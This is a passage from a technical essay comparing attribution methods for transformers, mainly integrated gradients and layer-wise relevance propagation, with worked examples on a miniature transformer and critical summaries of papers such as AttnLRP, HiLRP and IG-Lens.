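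The second step was a theorem that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) gives a counterexample. The symmetry axiom applies only to features that equal each other at both ends of the path, so a method can follow the straight line in those cases and bend in all others. Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) is a more practical case. It adapts the path to the model to reduce noise and includes an argument that the method preserves symmetry.

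Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the theorem by adding affine scale invariance, which requires scores not to depend on the units or zero point of an input. A temperature should get the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. We can then rescale every changing input to run from 0 to 1. These inputs now share the same start and end values, so symmetry applies to every pair and the path must follow the diagonal. Undoing the rescaling turns the diagonal into a straight line between the original points.

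This result covers only methods that use a single route. The Shapley value satisfies both axioms too, but it averages over many routes. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove that IG is unique without assuming a single route, but they need other axioms. One of these, proportionality, requires the scores to be proportional to the inputs whenever the output depends only on the inputs' sum. They admit that this requirement makes more sense for investors who pool their money than for the features of a model, and they doubt that there is a single best method.

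Another argument for the straight line in transformers is that the embedding space has no natural axes. If we rotate the space and adjust the weights to match, IG gives each token the same total score as before, but Shapley values computed by switching coordinates one by one would generally change. Shapley values computed by switching whole tokens avoid this problem.

### Choosing a baseline

The choice of route affects only how IG divides a given change. The choice of baseline determines which change it divides.

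| Baseline (u, v) | Route | Score of u | Score of v | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Straight line | 2.61 | 1.39 | 4 |
| (0, 0) | v first | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (0, 0) | u first | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| (0, 0) | Average of both orders | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| (1, 0) | Any without doubling back | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 2) | Any without doubling back | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (0, 4) | Straight line | 5.75 | −1.75 | 4 |

With (1, 0) or (0, 2) as the baseline, only one input changes, so the route no longer matters. The baseline (1, 0) gives all the credit to v, and (0, 2) gives it all to u. Both results are correct, because the first measures the effect of raising v with u already at 1, and the second that of raising u with v already at 2.

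Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. In the miniature transformer, every baseline with u = 0 meets this condition, but the score of v ranges from 1.39 to −1.75 in the table, so the condition doesn't determine the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues also want the baseline to contain no signal, as with a black image. Otherwise, someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until the model's output for "elephant" is zero and use it as the baseline, and the scores would partly reflect the alteration.

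If the baseline is a black image, black pixels don't differ from it and so get a score of zero, even if the model identifies a blackbird by its colour. One remedy is to average the scores over several baselines, such as a black and a white image or a sample of training images. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the averaged scores sum to f(x) minus the average output over those baselines.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use the all-zero embedding as the baseline. No word has this embedding, they acknowledge, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a word with no importance would, in the limit, have a zero vector. In their translation experiment, they zeroed every token except the start and end markers. Bau Lab lists alternatives, including padding tokens, mask tokens, the average embedding and random text.

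A baseline can also be another meaningful prompt. To explain why a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", we could use "The capital of Italy is" as the baseline. The position of "France" then gets all the attribution, and the words that the prompts share get zero. This baseline is right for studying what distinguishes France from Italy, but not for studying the role of "capital". Two forward passes give the score directly as the difference in output, so we need IG only when several tokens differ or when we want to split the score over the coordinates of the embedding.

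Some methods change the path instead of the baseline. Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients, for example, follows a curve that stays closer to real word embeddings. This addresses the concern about unnatural intermediate points but does not change the sum of the attributions.

### Numerical error near a zero baseline

Programs approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of f(x) − f(x′), though their translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the two values and adding points if they don't match.

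Normalisation makes this check especially important with a zero baseline. Consider a stream with a single coordinate x that passes through RMSNorm and an output weight w:

f(x) = wx / √(x² + ε)

With x = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the output rises from 0 at the baseline to almost exactly w. Nearly all of this rise happens very close to zero, because normalisation removes the size of its input. The output reaches 90% of w when the input is 0.0065.

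If we divide the line into 50 equal steps and take the gradient at the midpoint of each, the first point is at 0.01, where the output has already reached 95% of its final value. The average therefore misses most of the change:

| Midpoint steps | Share of the true change |
|---|---|
| 50 | 18% |
| 100 | 52% |
| 300 | 98% |

The trapezoid rule also samples the baseline, where the slope is 316w, so with 50 steps its estimate is more than three times the true change.

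Using more steps, or packing them more tightly near the baseline, corrects the sum. But if the stream has more than one coordinate, even the exact scores can change noticeably with ε when the output barely changes. In the earlier example with the stream (3, 4), the output is the first coordinate after RMSNorm, about 0.85. With a zero baseline and ε = 10⁻⁵, the exact IG scores are 4.49 and −3.65. Reducing ε to 10⁻⁶ changes the output by less than one part in a million, but the scores become 5.12 and −4.27.

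This happens because shrinking the stream makes the normalised output more sensitive to each coordinate. At a fraction α of the way from the baseline, the two coordinates' integrands are about 0.54/α and −0.54/α. These nearly cancel in the sum, but each integral alone would be infinite if ε didn't limit the integrand near α = 0. The individual scores therefore depend on the choice of ε, which can't be seen from their sum.

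A full transformer has the same steep region at its first normalisation, but its output also changes along the rest of the line, as the embeddings grow relative to the first block's output. A baseline such as the average embedding avoids the steep region if the line doesn't pass close to zero.

### Integrating along residual paths

The expansion of the gradient over residual paths holds at every point of IG's line. If we integrate each path's term separately, the results therefore sum to the change in output, not just to a rate of change. In the miniature transformer, this gives:

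| Residual path | From u | From v | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip both blocks | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| MLP only | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Attention, then MLP | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Sum | 2.61 | 1.39 | 4 |

The frozen map with a fixed ratio split the neuron's output of 1 into 1/3 for the MLP-only path and 2/3 for the mixed path. IG splits it into 0.22 and 0.78, because the attention output grows faster than u while the neuron is on. Both splits are complete, but IG's split also depends on the baseline and the route.

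We can split the scores over internal neurons in the same way. Write the network as G(H(x)), where H gives the values of all the neurons in one layer. The chain rule then gives neuron j the score

∫₀¹ ∂G/∂Hⱼ × dHⱼ/dα dα

Dhamdhere and colleagues named this quantity conductance in 2018. It multiplies the output's sensitivity to the neuron by the neuron's change along the line. The conductances sum to f(x) − f(x′) if H covers a complete cut, such as the whole residual stream at one depth. The neurons' activations usually follow a curve and can double back, even though the input moves in a straight line.

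The formula also works for part of an input, if we count only the change in each neuron that comes from that part. Lundstrom and colleagues tested this with ResNet-152, an image classifier, on a photograph of two traffic lights. When they removed the 1% of neurons in one layer that contributed most to the scores on the right-hand light, the scores moved to the other light and the model's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996. Removing the top 1% by total conductance instead scattered the scores over the image and lowered the confidence to 0.939. This suggests that applying the formula to one region can identify neurons specific to that region.

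### IG-Lens

*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) uses integration to find the layers at which a language model's prediction forms. Because the softmax is nonlinear, we can't convert the terms of direct logit attribution separately into probabilities. IG-Lens instead scores each layer's contribution to the target token's probability, and the scores sum exactly to the total change in probability.

The method works at a single token position. Let p(h) be the target's probability when we apply the logit lens (the final normalisation and unembedding) to a stream vector h. Nguyen draws a straight line from the average vector over all positions of the text to the stream at the first chosen layer, another from that layer to the next, and so on up to the last. A layer's score is the integral of the gradient of p along the line that ends at that layer.

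By the fundamental theorem, which Nguyen's proof uses for each line, the score of layer L is

p(h_L) − p(h_K)

where K is the previously chosen layer. The sum over all layers is then the last probability minus the baseline probability, because all the intermediate values cancel. This is correct, but it also means that the integral adds nothing. One could get the same scores by running the logit lens at each chosen layer and subtracting neighbouring values.

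Nguyen's default implementation confirms this. It divides each line into small steps and adds up the changes in p without computing any gradients. The intermediate values cancel, so the result is the same for 4 steps and 64, and one step would be enough. Nguyen calls the cancellation elementary and considers the exact sum for probabilities to be the contribution. But differences between logit-lens readings already provide that sum.

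Integration starts to matter when we split a layer's score between its attention block and MLP. If both add to the stream, we can take the inner product of each output with the gradient of p and integrate the two separately. The results sum to the layer's score, but the split depends on the integration path. Adding the attention output first and the MLP output second would generally give a different split from adding both at once.

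Nguyen's main example is Llama-3.2-1B answering a question about the capital of Vietnam, with scores for layers 12 to 16. For the word "is", layer 13 raises the probability by 0.753 and layer 14 by 0.188. For "anoi", the second half of "Hanoi", the last layer alone contributes 0.59. For "capital", layer 12 gets 0.959, but this score includes everything up to that layer because Nguyen chose no earlier layers. Layer 14 then lowers the probability by 0.081.

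These scores show when an answer becomes readable from the stream, but they don't identify which layer was responsible for it. A layer might write information that the final unembedding can't read but that a later attention head turns into the answer, and IG-Lens would attribute the answer to the later layer. Nguyen acknowledges this limitation and proposes testing the scores by removing layers to see whether the high-scoring ones matter most.

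### LIG

In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) asked whether IG scores for the parts of a layer combine into the IG scores for the whole layer. They used BERT-base, an older language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, and 1,700 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed text.

Suzuki and colleagues calculate three sets of scores for each layer and each output token j. The first measures how much each input token contributes to each head's output at j, and the second measures how much each head contributes to the layer's output at j, after the MLP. The third applies IG to the whole layer at once to measure how much each input token contributes to the layer's output. Because these outputs are vectors, they integrate the gradient of each output's distance from its baseline value, then rescale each set of scores to sum to one.

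To combine the parts, they multiply the token-to-head score by the head-to-output score and sum the products over the heads. The combined scores also sum to one. They then test the combined scores by measuring their Euclidean distance from the whole-layer scores.

| Baseline for the whole layer | Smallest average distance |
|---|---|
| Zero vector at every position | 0.769 |
| Token j's own vector at every position | 0.214 |
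| Token j's own vector, plus an estimated score for j | 0.784 |

For comparison, two lists that each give all the credit to a different token are 1.41 apart. Suzuki and colleagues warn against ranking results across rows, because each row compares the combined scores with a different set of whole-layer scores. Within each row, the best results depended mainly on the attention baseline, while switching between two MLP baselines changed the distance by at most about 0.001.

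A likely reason the rows differ is that the combined scores include only what passes through the heads. They hold fixed the copy of token j that skips attention, while the whole-layer scores include it. When every position starts from token j's own vector, token j doesn't change, so this copy contributes nothing and the distance is small. Adding an estimated score for token j brings the distance back up to 0.784. This pattern fits the explanation, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

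One such cause is that the method reduces each head's output to a distance. As with Unpack, a token can then get credit for changing a head's output in a direction that the MLP ignores. The chain rule preserves direction because it multiplies whole Jacobians.

Averaging before multiplying causes a mismatch even without these problems. In the miniature transformer, h rises from 0 to 3 along the straight line, and IG credits u with 2 of this rise and v with 1. The output y depends only on h, so IG credits h with the whole rise of 4 in y. Multiplying the shares gives u a score of 4 × 2/3 ≈ 2.67 and v a score of 1.33, whereas IG on the whole network gives 2.61 and 1.39. Both pairs sum to 4, and no route is missing. The scores differ because the neuron switches on late, when v accounts for a larger part of the rise in h than it does on average. The path terms in the earlier table include this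 effect, because the chain rule multiplies the derivatives at each point of the line before we integrate.

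## Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. It computes attributions in one backward pass, without the explicit baseline or the many gradient evaluations that integrated gradients needs.

### Conservation and the basic rules

LRP gives every number in the network a relevance, which is its share of the output. Write Rᵢ for the relevance of number i in one layer and Rⱼ for that of number j in the next. Conservation requires that

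Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ = f(x)

at every layer, where f(x) is the logit. If this holds all the way down to the embeddings, the token scores sum to the logit.

A linear layer computes zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ. The basic rule divides the relevance of zⱼ among the inputs in proportion to their contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wⱼᵢxᵢ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

An activation function such as ReLU or GELU has one input and one output, so LRP's identity rule passes the output's relevance to the input unchanged.

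Like Unpack's proportional split, the basic rule is unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 1 and −0.999, one unit of relevance turns into 1,000 for one input and −999 for the other. The ε rule limits this by moving the divisor away from zero:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢxᵢ / (zⱼ + ε sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

The γ rule, which Montavon and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead gives extra weight to contributions that agree in sign with zⱼ. For positive zⱼ it is

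Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wⱼᵢxᵢ + γ(wⱼᵢxᵢ)⁺) / (zⱼ + γ Σₖ(wⱼₖxₖ)⁺) × Rⱼ

where (·)⁺ keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. For negative zⱼ, the rule amplifies the negative contributions in the same way. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 3 and −2 and has a relevance of 1. With γ = 0, the two contributions get 3 and −2. With γ = 0.25 they get 2.14 and −1.14, and as γ grows they approach 1 and 0. Every one of these splits sums to 1, so conservation doesn't help to choose γ.

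The choice of rule can matter a great deal. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) deleted pixels from photographs, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order, and scored each method by the area between the two output curves. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, an LRP variant scored 2.53 when it used the ε rule throughout and 6.06 when it used the γ rule. They attribute the difference to noisy gradients in deep vision models. They saw no such noise in language models and kept the ε rule there.

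*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes LRP as a family of rules and says users should justify their choice for each layer. This advice is sound because the usual practice is informal. In the tutorial for LXT, the software library that implements AttnLRP, users run 15 combinations of γ values on an image and compare the heatmaps by eye (LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* calls this a simplification). Someone who picks the most convincing heatmap may choose an explanation that matches their expectations better than it matches the model.

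### Where relevance leaks

The contributions wⱼᵢxᵢ sum to zⱼ − bⱼ, so the inputs receive the fraction (zⱼ − bⱼ)/zⱼ of Rⱼ, and the bias receives the rest. Bach and colleagues treat a bias as an additional neuron with an activation of one, which conserves the total relevance, but the token scores alone still don't sum to the logit.

Leaving the bias out of the divisor makes the inputs' relevances sum to the neuron's relevance, but it can reverse their signs. Suppose the inputs contribute −1 and the bias contributes 2, so z = 1, and the neuron's relevance is also 1. With the bias in the divisor, the inputs get −1 and the bias gets 2. Without it, the divisor is −1 and the inputs get −1/−1 = 1, even though they lowered the neuron's value.

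The stabiliser ε also absorbs a fraction ε/(|zⱼ| + ε) of the relevance at each neuron. This fraction is negligible when |zⱼ| is much larger than ε but reaches one half when |zⱼ| = ε. In the example with contributions of 1 and −0.999, setting ε = 0.01 shrinks the scores to about 90.9 and −90.8. These sum to about 0.09, so the rule loses 91% of the relevance, much as Unpack's minimum divisor does.

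A third leak of relevance can occur in models that add a position vector to each word's embedding, as BERT does. LRP assigns part of the relevance to the position vectors. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that ignoring this part breaks conservation, even when every propagation rule conserves relevance.

### LRP as gradient times input with altered slopes

LRP looks quite different from backpropagation, but the basic rule turns into it after one substitution. Let aⱼ = σ(zⱼ) be a neuron's output, and write its relevance as Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ. At the logit, the relevance is the logit itself, so g = 1 there. The basic rule then gives

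Rᵢ = xᵢ Σⱼ wⱼᵢ (σ(zⱼ)/zⱼ) gⱼ

The sum after xᵢ is the g of the layer below. Ordinary backpropagation computes the same sum with the derivative σ′(zⱼ) in place of the ratio σ(zⱼ)/zⱼ. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) extends this down to the input by induction, proving that LRP is gradient times input with each neuron's derivative σ′(zⱼ) replaced by σ(zⱼ)/zⱼ.

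LRP is therefore an adjoint method in which the user chooses the slopes. For SiLU, the ratio of output to input is the gate from the earlier example, so applying the identity rule to the activation is equivalent to freezing the gate.

The substitution also shows why the basic rule is often more stable than it looks. A neuron with a tiny output usually has tiny relevance too, so the division by zⱼ cancels. This cancellation fails for activation functions that are nonzero at zero. A sigmoid returns 0.5 there, so the ratio of its output to z grows without limit as z approaches 0. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) notes that such an exploding ratio makes the basic rule unusable.

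LRP gives the same result as gradient times input when the ratio f(z)/z equals the derivative f′(z) at every neuron. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) gives the conditions as piecewise linear activations, biases included in the divisor and ε approaching zero. The linear pieces must also pass through the origin, as those of ReLU do. A piecewise linear function that equals z from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1 fails this condition, because at z = 2 its ratio is 0.5 and its derivative is 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which describes a newer version of DeepLIFT, relied on the equivalence to test gradient times input in place of LRP. Its comparison therefore does not apply to LRP for transformers, whose activations, products and normalisations all break the conditions.

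Software can implement the altered-slope form by changing a few local derivatives and leaving the rest to the standard backward pass. According to LXT's *Quickstart*, this gives the same scores as the original AttnLRP more efficiently. LXT's *How does the Input*Gradient Framework work?* credits the reformulation to Arras and colleagues.

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, describe an LRP pass as a product of matrices, one per layer, like the product of Jacobians in the chain rule. Each entry is a share of relevance instead of a partial derivative. Conservation means that every column sums to 1, but the entries can still be large and of opposite sign, so a fixed total doesn't limit the size of individual scores.

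Binder and colleagues derive limits on the scores from the β rule, which distributes 1 + β units of relevance over the positive contributions and −β over the negative ones. With β = 0 and a starting relevance of 1, all scores lie between 0 and 1. With β above 0, the upper limit on the positive scores grows exponentially with depth. Neither limit depends on the size of the weights. Binder and colleagues count this as robustness and also use it to explain why randomising a model's weights has little effect on LRP's scores. This insensitivity to randomisation is a drawback, since an explanation of a trained model should change when the training is undone.

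### Rules for attention and normalisation

Transformers need three more rules, for products, the softmax and normalisation. The two main variants of LRP differ on products and the softmax:

| Operation | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights times values | All relevance to the values | Half to each |
| Softmax | No relevance passes | First-order expansion |
| Queries times keys | No relevance arrives | Half to each |
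| Normalisation | Divisor fixed | Divisor fixed |

CP-LRP comes from *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022), which identified attention heads and LayerNorm as the main reasons gradient-based explanations of transformers are unreliable. To address this, CP-LRP treats the attention weights and the normalisation divisor as constants in the backward pass. In a model with ordinary activations, this is the same as the frozen decomposition.

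AttnLRP also sends relevance through the attention weights. Applying the basic rule to each factor of a product in turn would give each factor the full relevance and double the total, so Achtibat and colleagues halve it. For a head with output Oᵢₚ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼVⱼₚ, where p runs over the coordinates of the value vectors, the weight aᵢⱼ receives

R(aᵢⱼ) = Σₚ aᵢⱼVⱼₚ / (2Oᵢₚ) × R(Oᵢₚ)

and Vⱼₚ receives the same expression summed over i instead of p. A product of N factors gives each factor 1/N. Achtibat and colleagues derive the equal split from the Shapley value with a baseline of zero, since a product stays at zero until its last factor is present. In the altered-gradient form, the rule simply halves the gradient at every product.

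The softmax is harder because of the problem that LTP ran into, its positive output for scores of zero. Achtibat and colleagues treat this default output as a hidden bias and let it absorb relevance. If sⱼ is the attention score that produces the weight aⱼ, their rule is

R(sⱼ) = sⱼ (R(aⱼ) − aⱼ Σₖ R(aₖ))

This is the score multiplied by the softmax's true derivative, the same treatment that LTP gives to queries and keys.

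For example, suppose a head attends to two tokens with scores of 2 and 0 and values of 1 and 0. The attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 0.88. If the output's relevance is also 0.88, the values and the weights each get 0.44. The softmax rule passes only 0.105 of the weights' share on to the scores. The hidden bias absorbs the other 0.335, which is 38% of the head's relevance.

The split of relevance between the two scores is also partly arbitrary. If we add 3 to both scores, the attention weights and the output stay the same. The scores' relevance still totals 0.105, but one token's score now gets 0.26 and the other's gets −0.16.

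Earlier variants of LRP avoided the loss by using the identity rule for the softmax or by spreading the hidden bias equally over the inputs. Both methods strictly conserve relevance at each step, but they can assign relevance to a score of zero, and the rule for the layer below then divides by that zero. When Achtibat and colleagues tried them with Llama 2-7B on a question about Mount Everest, the relevance values ranged from −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵ and the heatmap looked like random noise. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, the values stayed between −4 and 4.

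Normalisation has the opposite problem. Ali and colleagues show that a first-order expansion of LayerNorm at the actual input leaves nearly all the relevance with the bias term. This is the same zero total that follows from Euler's theorem. If the divisor is treated as a constant, relevance passes through unchanged. Achtibat and colleagues derive this identity rule by expanding around zero instead.

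### The same function, written in two ways

The miniature transformer's output, y = 4, is the sum of h = 3 and the neuron's output of 1. So h receives a relevance of 3 directly, and the neuron receives 1. The neuron's input is 3 − 2 = 1, so the basic rule passes 3 to h and −2 to the bias. The total relevance of h is therefore 6.

Since h = u + uv = 1 + 2, the direct copy of u receives a relevance of 2 and the product uv receives 4. The equal split gives each factor half of the product's relevance, so u totals 4 and v totals 2, the same scores as under LTP. CP-LRP holds v fixed and gives all of the product's relevance to u, for a total of 6, as in the frozen decomposition with the slope fixed.

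The first block can also be written as h = u(1 + v), which has the same output and gradient at every input. The block is now a single product of 1 and 3. The equal split gives 3 to u and 3 to 1 + v, which passes 1 to the constant and 2 to v.

| Rule for the product | Form of h | u | v | Constant 1 | Bias of −2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | u + uv | 4 | 2 | none | −2 | 4 |
| Equal split | u(1 + v) | 3 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
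| v fixed | u + uv | 6 | 0 | none | −2 | 4 |
| v fixed | u(1 + v) | 6 | 0 | none | −2 | 4 |

The equal split therefore fails implementation invariance. It conserves relevance in both forms, but rewriting the formula moves a quarter of u's score to a constant. Integrated gradients gives 2.61 and 1.39 in either form. The scores from fixing v also don't change between forms, but only because we chose to fix the same quantity in both.

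### HiLRP: conservation in practice

Even if each rule provably conserves relevance, a real implementation may not. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani et al., 2026) divides the sum of the relevance scores by the logit, so 1 means exact conservation. It studies vision transformers that shrink the image grid from stage to stage, such as Swin and PVT, for which AttnLRP has no complete set of rules.

HiLRP sorts the operations of these models into four types: linear maps, products of two input-dependent quantities, normalisations and gates, and rearrangements that move numbers without combining them. Each type has one rule that conserves relevance, and a chain of steps that each conserve relevance also conserves it overall. A new architecture that contains only these four types therefore needs no new derivation. For products, HiLRP follows CP-LRP and holds one factor fixed.

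Nishankar and colleagues compared it with AttnLRP applied to the same models without new rules. They also recorded how often the highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in the picture.

| Model | AttnLRP: sum | AttnLRP: hits | HiLRP: sum | HiLRP: hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 98% | 0.77 | 96% |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 80% | 0.38 | 98% |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 84% | 0.13 | 96% |
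| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 93% | 0.35 | 97% |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 89% | 0.16 | 96% |

The zeros come from normalisation layers that the AttnLRP rules missed. If the divisor in even one layer is not held constant, the total is zero, as Euler's theorem predicts, and the software raises no error. HiLRP checks for such layers and stops the run if it finds one. Heatmaps that summed to zero still pointed to the object in at least 80% of cases, so a localisation test would not have revealed the fault. That test is also lenient, since the objects are large and central, and a fixed blob in the middle of the image does well on it.

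HiLRP's sums are better but still far from 1. Nishankar and colleagues describe conservation as exact for tokens and approximate for pixels, and they attribute the deviation to the γ rule in the layers that take the image as input. But the γ rule as printed divides by the sum of the same terms it distributes, so it should lose only what ε absorbs. The formula alone doesn't explain a loss of up to 87%. They also write that conservation holds for every γ, but report among the limitations that relevance in EfficientViT-B2 grows sharply as γ approaches zero.

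In an ablation, the first-order softmax rule kept 0.29 of the relevance, while fixed attention weights kept 0.82. The softmax rule produced heatmaps that located objects better on ViT-B, but Nishankar and colleagues chose fixed weights because they wanted scores that divide up the logit.

A ranking can still be useful when the scores have a low sum. On EfficientViT-B2, HiLRP's scores for image segments had a rank correlation of 0.42 with estimated Shapley values, compared with 0.28 for integrated gradients. On Swin-T and PVT-v2, the correlations were 0.53 for HiLRP and between 0.19 and 0.28 for integrated gradients.

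### When LRP diverges from leave-one-out

A more direct test is to remove a token and see how the output changes. The leave-one-out score of input i is

LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

Leave-one-out depends only on the function the network computes, so it is implementation invariant, but it needs a forward pass for every token. In a linear network, LRP gives the same scores in one backward pass. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines how closely the two methods agree when the network contains products and softmaxes.

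Leave-one-out is not complete. In the miniature transformer, setting u to zero lowers y by 4 and setting v to zero lowers it by 3, so the leave-one-out scores sum to 7. No method whose scores sum to 4 can match both of these scores, although it could match their proportions.

The analytic part of the study examines AttnLRP's product rule, which splits relevance equally between two factors. Take x₁x₂x₃ with values 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, then x₃ gets 12, and x₁ and x₂ get 6 each. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), then x₁ gets 12 and the others get 6 each. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in both cases. Sundararajan and colleagues had already shown that LRP can fail implementation invariance when ReLUs are rearranged, but You and colleagues were the first to prove that AttnLRP's product rule can fail it too.

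To see whether this matters on real data, You et al. trained an attention model without a softmax on small images of handwritten digits. Without the softmax, one can multiply queries, keys and values in either order. They built one network for each order and gave both the same weights, so the two always produced the same output. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79. The two sets of scores had correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out.

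Integrated gradients necessarily gave identical scores for both networks, but their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so invariance evidently does not guarantee that scores agree with the effects of removal.

This failure cannot occur in a standard transformer because the softmax between the two multiplications fixes their order. However, the miniature transformer shows that factoring out a common term has the same effect as regrouping, and a softmax doesn't prevent factoring.

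You and colleagues suggest applying one rule to a larger block instead of a rule to each step, but they leave developing such a rule to future work. This would help in their own example, x₁x₂x₃, where AttnLRP's rule for N factors gives each input 8 if we treat the product as one operation. Similarly, the Shapley values of the whole first block in the miniature transformer are 2 for u and 1 for v, whether we write it as u + uv or u(1 + v). However, exact Shapley values are hard to compute for a block with many inputs.

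### The BERT experiments

The experiments compare AttnLRP with CP-LRP on BERT-base, using film-review sentences from SST and longer reviews from IMDB. In one test, You and colleagues masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the logit, and correlated these changes with each method's scores. They also ran a deletion test like that of Achtibat and colleagues, in which a higher result is better.

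| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Deletion, SST | Deletion, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

On SST, fixing the attention weights more than doubles the correlation with leave-one-out. On IMDB it makes almost no difference, which You and colleagues think may be because the features of longer texts are more correlated. On the deletion test, however, AttnLRP does slightly better on SST and CP-LRP does better on IMDB. Both LRP variants also beat leave-one-out on deletion. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one token at a time, so it poorly predicts the effect of removing many together, and a low correlation with it doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong.

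The correlations also need some caution because You et al. rescale each set of scores to sum to one. If the original sum is negative, this flips all the signs and reverses the correlation for that text. Methods whose totals are often negative would therefore look worse than they are.

The layer-wise ablation starts from AttnLRP and fixes the attention weights in only some of BERT's 12 layers. On SST, fixing them in the first six layers raises the correlation from 0.22 to 0.29, while fixing them in the last six raises it to 0.55, slightly more than fixing them in all 12. Among single layers, layer 10 has the largest effect, raising the correlation to 0.32.

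You et al. conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. The SST results support this, but the IMDB results only partly do. On IMDB, the correlation starts at 0.25, peaks at 0.30 when the first seven to nine layers have fixed weights, and falls to 0.20 when only the last two layers do. So sending relevance through the softmax in the final layers helped on these longer reviews.

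They offer two explanations for the errors. The first is that equal scores produce uniform attention, which is a default rather than evidence, yet LRP still spreads relevance over the inputs. This objection is weaker against AttnLRP than against older variants, because its softmax rule assigns no relevance to a score of zero. The second is that a first-order expansion describes only small changes, but removing a token can be a large change. When scores are large but similar, attention is nearly uniform and the local derivative indicates little about the effect of removing a token.

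The study covers one language model and one small linear-attention network. Masking tokens also produces texts unlike those in the training data, as You and colleagues acknowledge.

### The case for propagating through the softmax

Achtibat and colleagues object that fixed attention weights leave queries and keys with no attribution, so their role cannot be studied. In the Everest example, AttnLRP gave the highest score to the correct height in the passage, while CP-LRP concentrated on the start-of-text token and also highlighted irrelevant words such as "attracts".

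*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) defends a dedicated softmax rule by arguing that each attention weight depends on all the scores, so relevance cannot simply pass from each weight to its own score. This is a good argument against the identity rule, but it doesn't apply to CP-LRP, which passes no relevance through the softmax.

The stronger defence is the empirical results below. The first three rows show the area between deletion curves, and the last two show how often the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer in a reading-comprehension test.

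| Model and data | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, photographs (γ rule) | 6.06 | 6.19 |
| Llama 2-7B, film reviews | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| Llama 2-7B, Wikipedia | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Flan-T5-XL, questions | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, questions | 0.50 | 0.96 |

AttnLRP wins every row, but much of its advantage may come from how it treats gates rather than attention. Mixtral has gated MLPs and a softmax that routes each token to a few of its MLPs, and Achtibat and colleagues attribute the large gap there to these parts. Llama 2 also has gated MLPs. Flan-T5 has neither part by their description, and its gap is 3 points. BERT also has neither, and there the two methods split the deletion tests. AttnLRP's treatment of gates could be combined with fixed attention weights.

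Achtibat and colleagues also used relevance to find neurons worth changing. The model Phi-1.5 completes "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and one of the most relevant neurons responds to texts about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron for sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. The example shows that relevance can locate meaningful neurons. But both neurons are in MLPs, which CP-LRP can also score, and amplifying a neuron that promotes words about sweets would probably change the answer no matter how they had found it.

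For standard vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues recommend fixed attention weights when speed matters, because the softmax rule that works best with γ takes more computation and improves only slightly on CP-LRP.

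## Propagating finite changes backward

Integrated gradients needs many gradient evaluations before its scores sum to the difference in output, while layer-wise relevance propagation needs one backward pass but can lose relevance at biases and in the softmax. A third approach runs the model on two inputs and replaces each derivative in backpropagation with a slope that reproduces the actual change between the two runs. One backward pass then gives scores that sum to the difference in output.

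### Secant slopes

For a function of one variable, the slope we need is that of the secant, the straight line through the two observed points:

(f(z₁) − f(z₀)) / (z₁ − z₀)

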